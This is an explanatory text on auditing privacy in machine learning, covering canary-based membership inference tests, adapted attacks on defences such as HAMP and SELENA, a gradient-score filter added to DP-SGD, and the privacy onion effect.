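Few auditors can train 20,000 models, so Aerni and colleagues planted 500 canaries designed to be as exposed as the most exposed real record, and trained 64 models, each with a random half of the canaries. For ordinary training, images with random wrong labels were about as exposed as that record. Using the 500 most exposed real images instead would have understated the worst case, giving a true positive rate of 63% rather than 99.9%.

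### Weak attacks flatter defences

Aerni and colleagues then retested five defences that have no privacy budget. The table shows the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%, first for a standard attack on random images, then for an attack and canaries chosen to suit each defence. The DP-SGD rows give results from the same tests on differentially private training with very little noise.

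| Training method | How it is meant to protect records | Test accuracy | Standard test | Adapted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100% |
| SELENA | Learns about each image only from models that never saw it | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Data-free distillation | Trains the final model on synthetic images only | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| RelaxLoss | Keeps the training loss above a set level | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
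| Self-supervised learning (MoCo) | Learns image features without labels | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| HAMP | Hides how confident the model is | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 3,558 | Clipping and noise | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 180 million | Clipping and noise | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 1.1 billion | Clipping and noise | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

HAMP replaces the model's confidence values but keeps its predicted label. The standard attack failed because it relies on those values. The adapted attack showed the model 18 shifted or mirrored versions of an image and recorded which ones it labelled correctly, because a model tends to label more of these versions correctly if it has memorised the image.

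SELENA's privacy proof covers less than it seems to. SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model on each image using only predictions from models that never saw that image. On their own, these predictions leak nothing about the image, but the final model also learns from predictions on all the other training images. If one of those closely resembles a mislabelled image, the wrong label can reach the final model through it. Mislabelled canaries alone gave a true positive rate of 13.8%. When Aerni and colleagues added a near-copy of each canary to the pool of possible training images, the rate rose to 52.7%. It reached 99.7% when the copies were always in the training data.

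Data-free distillation looked the safest of the five in the standard test but was the second worst in the adapted one, even though its final model is never trained on a real photograph. Ponomareva and colleagues call it a common and dangerous misconception that synthetic data is inherently private.

### A useless budget and a good test result

Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD for accuracy without requiring a small ε. When models trained with DP-SGD and HAMP had about the same accuracy, the attacker found a tenth as many canaries with DP-SGD. Earlier evaluations had missed this because they compared new defences only with DP-SGD models below 80% accuracy. Researchers had required a small ε for DP-SGD, although the competing defences had no ε.

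The proven ε is 3,558, which is too large to give a meaningful guarantee. An attack with a true positive rate of 2.7% at a false positive rate of 0.1% gives an ε of about 3.3 by the generic formula, with no allowance for sampling error. Aerni and colleagues argue that DP-SGD is still a good practical defence at this noise level, and that developers can use the same software whether or not they need a meaningful proof.

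The objection to the other defences applies to DP-SGD too. Aerni and colleagues used the standard attack on the final model because they knew of no better one. A stronger attack may raise the 2.7% figure, and the privacy guarantee at ε = 3,558 is too weak to limit the increase. The comparison also covers only CIFAR-10, and DP-SGD's advantage disappeared at the highest accuracy, where it exposed more canaries at 91.9% than SELENA did at 93.1%.

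One explanation for the loss of privacy at high accuracy is that a model may have to memorise rare examples to classify similar ones correctly. If so, no defence could both reach the highest accuracy and hide the most unusual records without using public data.

### Minimising the measured epsilon

Modi and colleagues accept that empirical tests can mislead, but propose that developers treat lowering the measured ε as a separate goal, alongside lowering the proven one. They argue that auditors can match the measured figure to the attacks possible in a given setting, whereas the usual proof assumes an attacker who sees every step of training. They expect the goal to change as auditors find better attacks, and hope that designers will respond with better defences. If a defence withstands attacks for long enough, theorists may be able to prove why it works.

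Their own defence is a filter added to DP-SGD.

1. Whenever a batch includes a record, the program computes a score for it. In most experiments, the score is the largest single coordinate of the record's gradient.
2. After each pass over the data, the program drops the five highest-scoring records in each class.
3. A dropped record contributes a gradient of zero for the rest of training.

Over 100 passes, this removes 8.3% of the MNIST training images and 10% of the CIFAR-10 ones.

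The proven budget stays the same because the score depends only on the record and on the current model, which the budget already covers. Suppose a dataset contains records with scores of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, and its neighbour also contains Alice's record, with a score of 8. If the program drops the two highest-scoring records from each, the first dataset keeps 5, 3 and 1, and the second keeps 7, 5, 3 and 1. The datasets still differ by one record, so the next training step has the same guarantee, and the accountant can combine the steps as usual.

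This argument fails if the score compares each record with the average gradient. Alice's record would then shift the average and change every other record's score, so the program might drop many records from one dataset that it keeps in the other.

The example also shows why the proven ε does not fall. The filter removed Alice's record, but her presence kept the record with a score of 7 from being removed. If that record is Bob's, an attacker who can detect it can still infer that Alice took part.

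### How the filter performed

Modi and colleagues tested the filter with a proven ε of 10. They trained 200 models with each canary and 200 without. The attacker saw only the final model. ClipBKD is the image that Jagielski and colleagues crafted.

| Dataset | Canary | Measured ε without filter | Measured ε with filter | Accuracy without filter | Accuracy with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ClipBKD | 2.93 | 0 | 71.0% | 70.9% |
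| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial image | 1.14 | 0.07 | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mislabelled image | 0.47 | 0 | 71.4% | 70.6% |
| MNIST | ClipBKD | 3.46 | 0 | 98.6% | 97.9% |
| MNIST | Adversarial image | 3.03 | 0 | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| MNIST | Mislabelled image | 2.45 | 0.69 | 98.6% | 97.9% |

The filter lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point in these tests, although on MNIST the number of errors rises by about half. In another set of tests, the largest drop was on the shopping records, from 87.7% to 83.1% at the same budget.

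The filter also did well against the attack that broke HAMP. In a test without differential privacy, the attack found 0.95% of mislabelled canaries at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 28.5% when the model was defended with HAMP. The filter removes mislabelled images from training instead of hiding the signs that the model has memorised them.

A model can leak information even when an audit measures zero leakage. If an audit uses 200 models on each side and the attack makes 86 errors (43%) on each, the result is too close to guessing for the audit to certify any leakage. But a true error rate of 43% on both sides corresponds to a μ of about 0.35, or an ε of about 1.3.

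The size of the improvement also depends on the statistical shortcuts in the reported figures. Without them, the threshold is chosen on half of the models and the generic formula is applied to the rest, and filtering lowers the ClipBKD result on CIFAR-10 only from 0.25 to 0. Most of the reported drop from 2.93 is therefore an estimate, although the filtered figure is lower under both methods.

The filter was less effective against many canaries at once. Modi and colleagues planted 500 mislabelled images in CIFAR-10, and the filter reduced the ε measured for the whole group only from 3.54 to 2.67. When they set aside half of the models to choose the threshold, the Gaussian estimate rose from 1.18 to 1.43.

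### Attacks that target the filter

Modi and colleagues tried to build an image that would leak without triggering the filter. They started with an MNIST image with a wrong label and adjusted its pixels over 50 rounds, rewarding a low loss on the wrong label and penalising any score above the filter's threshold. When they optimised only for the low loss, the filter dropped the image after about six of the 100 passes. With the penalty, the image lasted about 17 passes at best.

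The altered image was also easier to hide because it leaked less even without the filter, with an ε of 1.96 compared with 2.45 for the original. With the filter, its ε was 0. This was only one attempt, from one kind of starting image, and the optimisation used the untrained model's loss as a stand-in for the loss after training. A better optimisation might find an image that stays in training and still leaks.

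The protection weakened when the attacker could insert gradients directly. In one test, the attacker watched a separate training run to learn the filter's threshold, then inserted 500 copies of a gradient just below that threshold. The attack made no errors with or without the filter, and in both cases the measured ε for the group was 27.26, the highest value this method can give with 200 models per side.

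In another test, the filter increased the measured leakage. The attacker inserted 500 gradients of size 1 in one parameter and 600 gradients of size 5/6 in the opposite direction. Without the filter, the two groups cancelled out, and the measured ε for all the inserted gradients together was 4.43. The filter dropped the larger gradients, which left nothing to cancel the smaller ones, and the measured ε rose to 27.26. Neither result contradicts the proven ε of 10, which applies to one record rather than to hundreds.

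The attacker in these tests needs to control gradients and know the filter's settings. A developer who computes all the gradients can rule out such an attacker. Modi and colleagues could not reproduce the cancelling attack with ordinary inputs.

### Less leakage or a blind spot?

Modi and colleagues leave two explanations open. Either the filtered training really leaks less than the proof allows, or current canaries cannot detect what it leaks.

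The first explanation is plausible for conspicuous records. If the program drops a record after six of 100 passes, that record takes part in only about 6% of the steps it would otherwise have joined. By the square-root rule, its μ falls from 2 to about 0.5, which corresponds to an ε of about 2. An attacker who sees only the final model should learn even less, because more than 90 passes of noisy training follow the record's removal.

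But the true ε depends on the worst record, and the filter might keep that record. A gradient can have the full clipped length and still score low if it is spread evenly over all the parameters. In a model with a million parameters, its largest coordinate is only a thousandth of the clipping norm. When Nasr and colleagues let the attacker see every update, canaries with gradients of this kind revealed almost as much as a gradient concentrated in one parameter. The filter would probably keep such a canary for the whole run, so the true ε against this stronger attacker is probably still close to 10.

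For images and an attacker with only the final model, the question is open. HAMP and SELENA are a reason for caution, because both looked safe until someone designed an attack for them. Modi and colleagues did try to attack their own filter, and they also have a privacy budget, which those defences lack. Even if every audit turns out to be too weak, the budget of 10 still limits an attacker with a 1% false positive rate to finding about 37% of the records.

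Making the measured ε a target also makes it less informative. Auditors plant strange images as canaries because it is easy to detect whether a model was trained on them, but the filter removes strange images. A low ε therefore partly reflects how well the filter recognises the auditor's usual canaries, and a developer who wants to learn more has to commission new ones.

### Removing exposed records can expose others

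The filter drops thousands of records that stand out. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tested whether removing the most exposed records protects the rest in ordinary training. They ranked all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by how reliably an attacker could tell whether a model had trained on them, removed the 5,000 most exposed and trained new models on the others.

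At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the attack had originally found 1.5% of all training images, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that remained. After the removal, it found 0.6% of those 45,000, about six times as many, even though they had looked safe.

Removing 5,000 random images had almost no effect on the attack, so the smaller dataset did not cause the loss of protection. Extra capacity to memorise the remaining images did not cause it either, because filling the gap with 5,000 mislabelled images from another dataset did not restore the protection.

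The effect appears to be local. An unusual image is less conspicuous when the data contain even more unusual ones of the same kind. For one image, removing ten carefully chosen others raised the attack's success from 66% to 81%.

An audit and Thudi and colleagues' figures for single records apply only to the dataset that was tested, whereas the budget covers every dataset. The dataset can change after an audit because people can ask a company to delete their data from a model. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could request deletions to expose a particular person.

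Modi and colleagues checked whether their filter has the same side effect. They trained 1,000 models on MNIST with the filter, half with a blank canary and half without, and computed an ε for every other training image from the models' losses on it. None was close to the ε the canary had without the filter. However, only the canary's membership varied between these models, so the test can show whether the loss on another image reveals the canary's presence, but not whether an attacker could detect that other image. Testing that would require training models with and without each image, as Carlini and colleagues did.

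The filter also affects minority groups more. Modi and colleagues tested it on a two-class version of MNIST (even and odd digits) in which most images in each class are one colour and the rest another. When the rarer colour made up 0.5% of a class, the filter removed all of those images and about 1% of the others. When it made up 5%, the filter removed between a fifth and just over a quarter of the rarer images, and at 25% it removed 3% to 4% of them. The model's accuracy fell more for the rarer groups.

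These are also the records that leak most. At 25%, without the filter, the measured ε was 1.15 for a canary in the rarer colour and 0.04 for one in the common colour. In the hospital's data, the filter would tend to drop patients with a rare disease first. Their scans would leak less, but the model would also learn less about diagnosing them, which ε does not measure.
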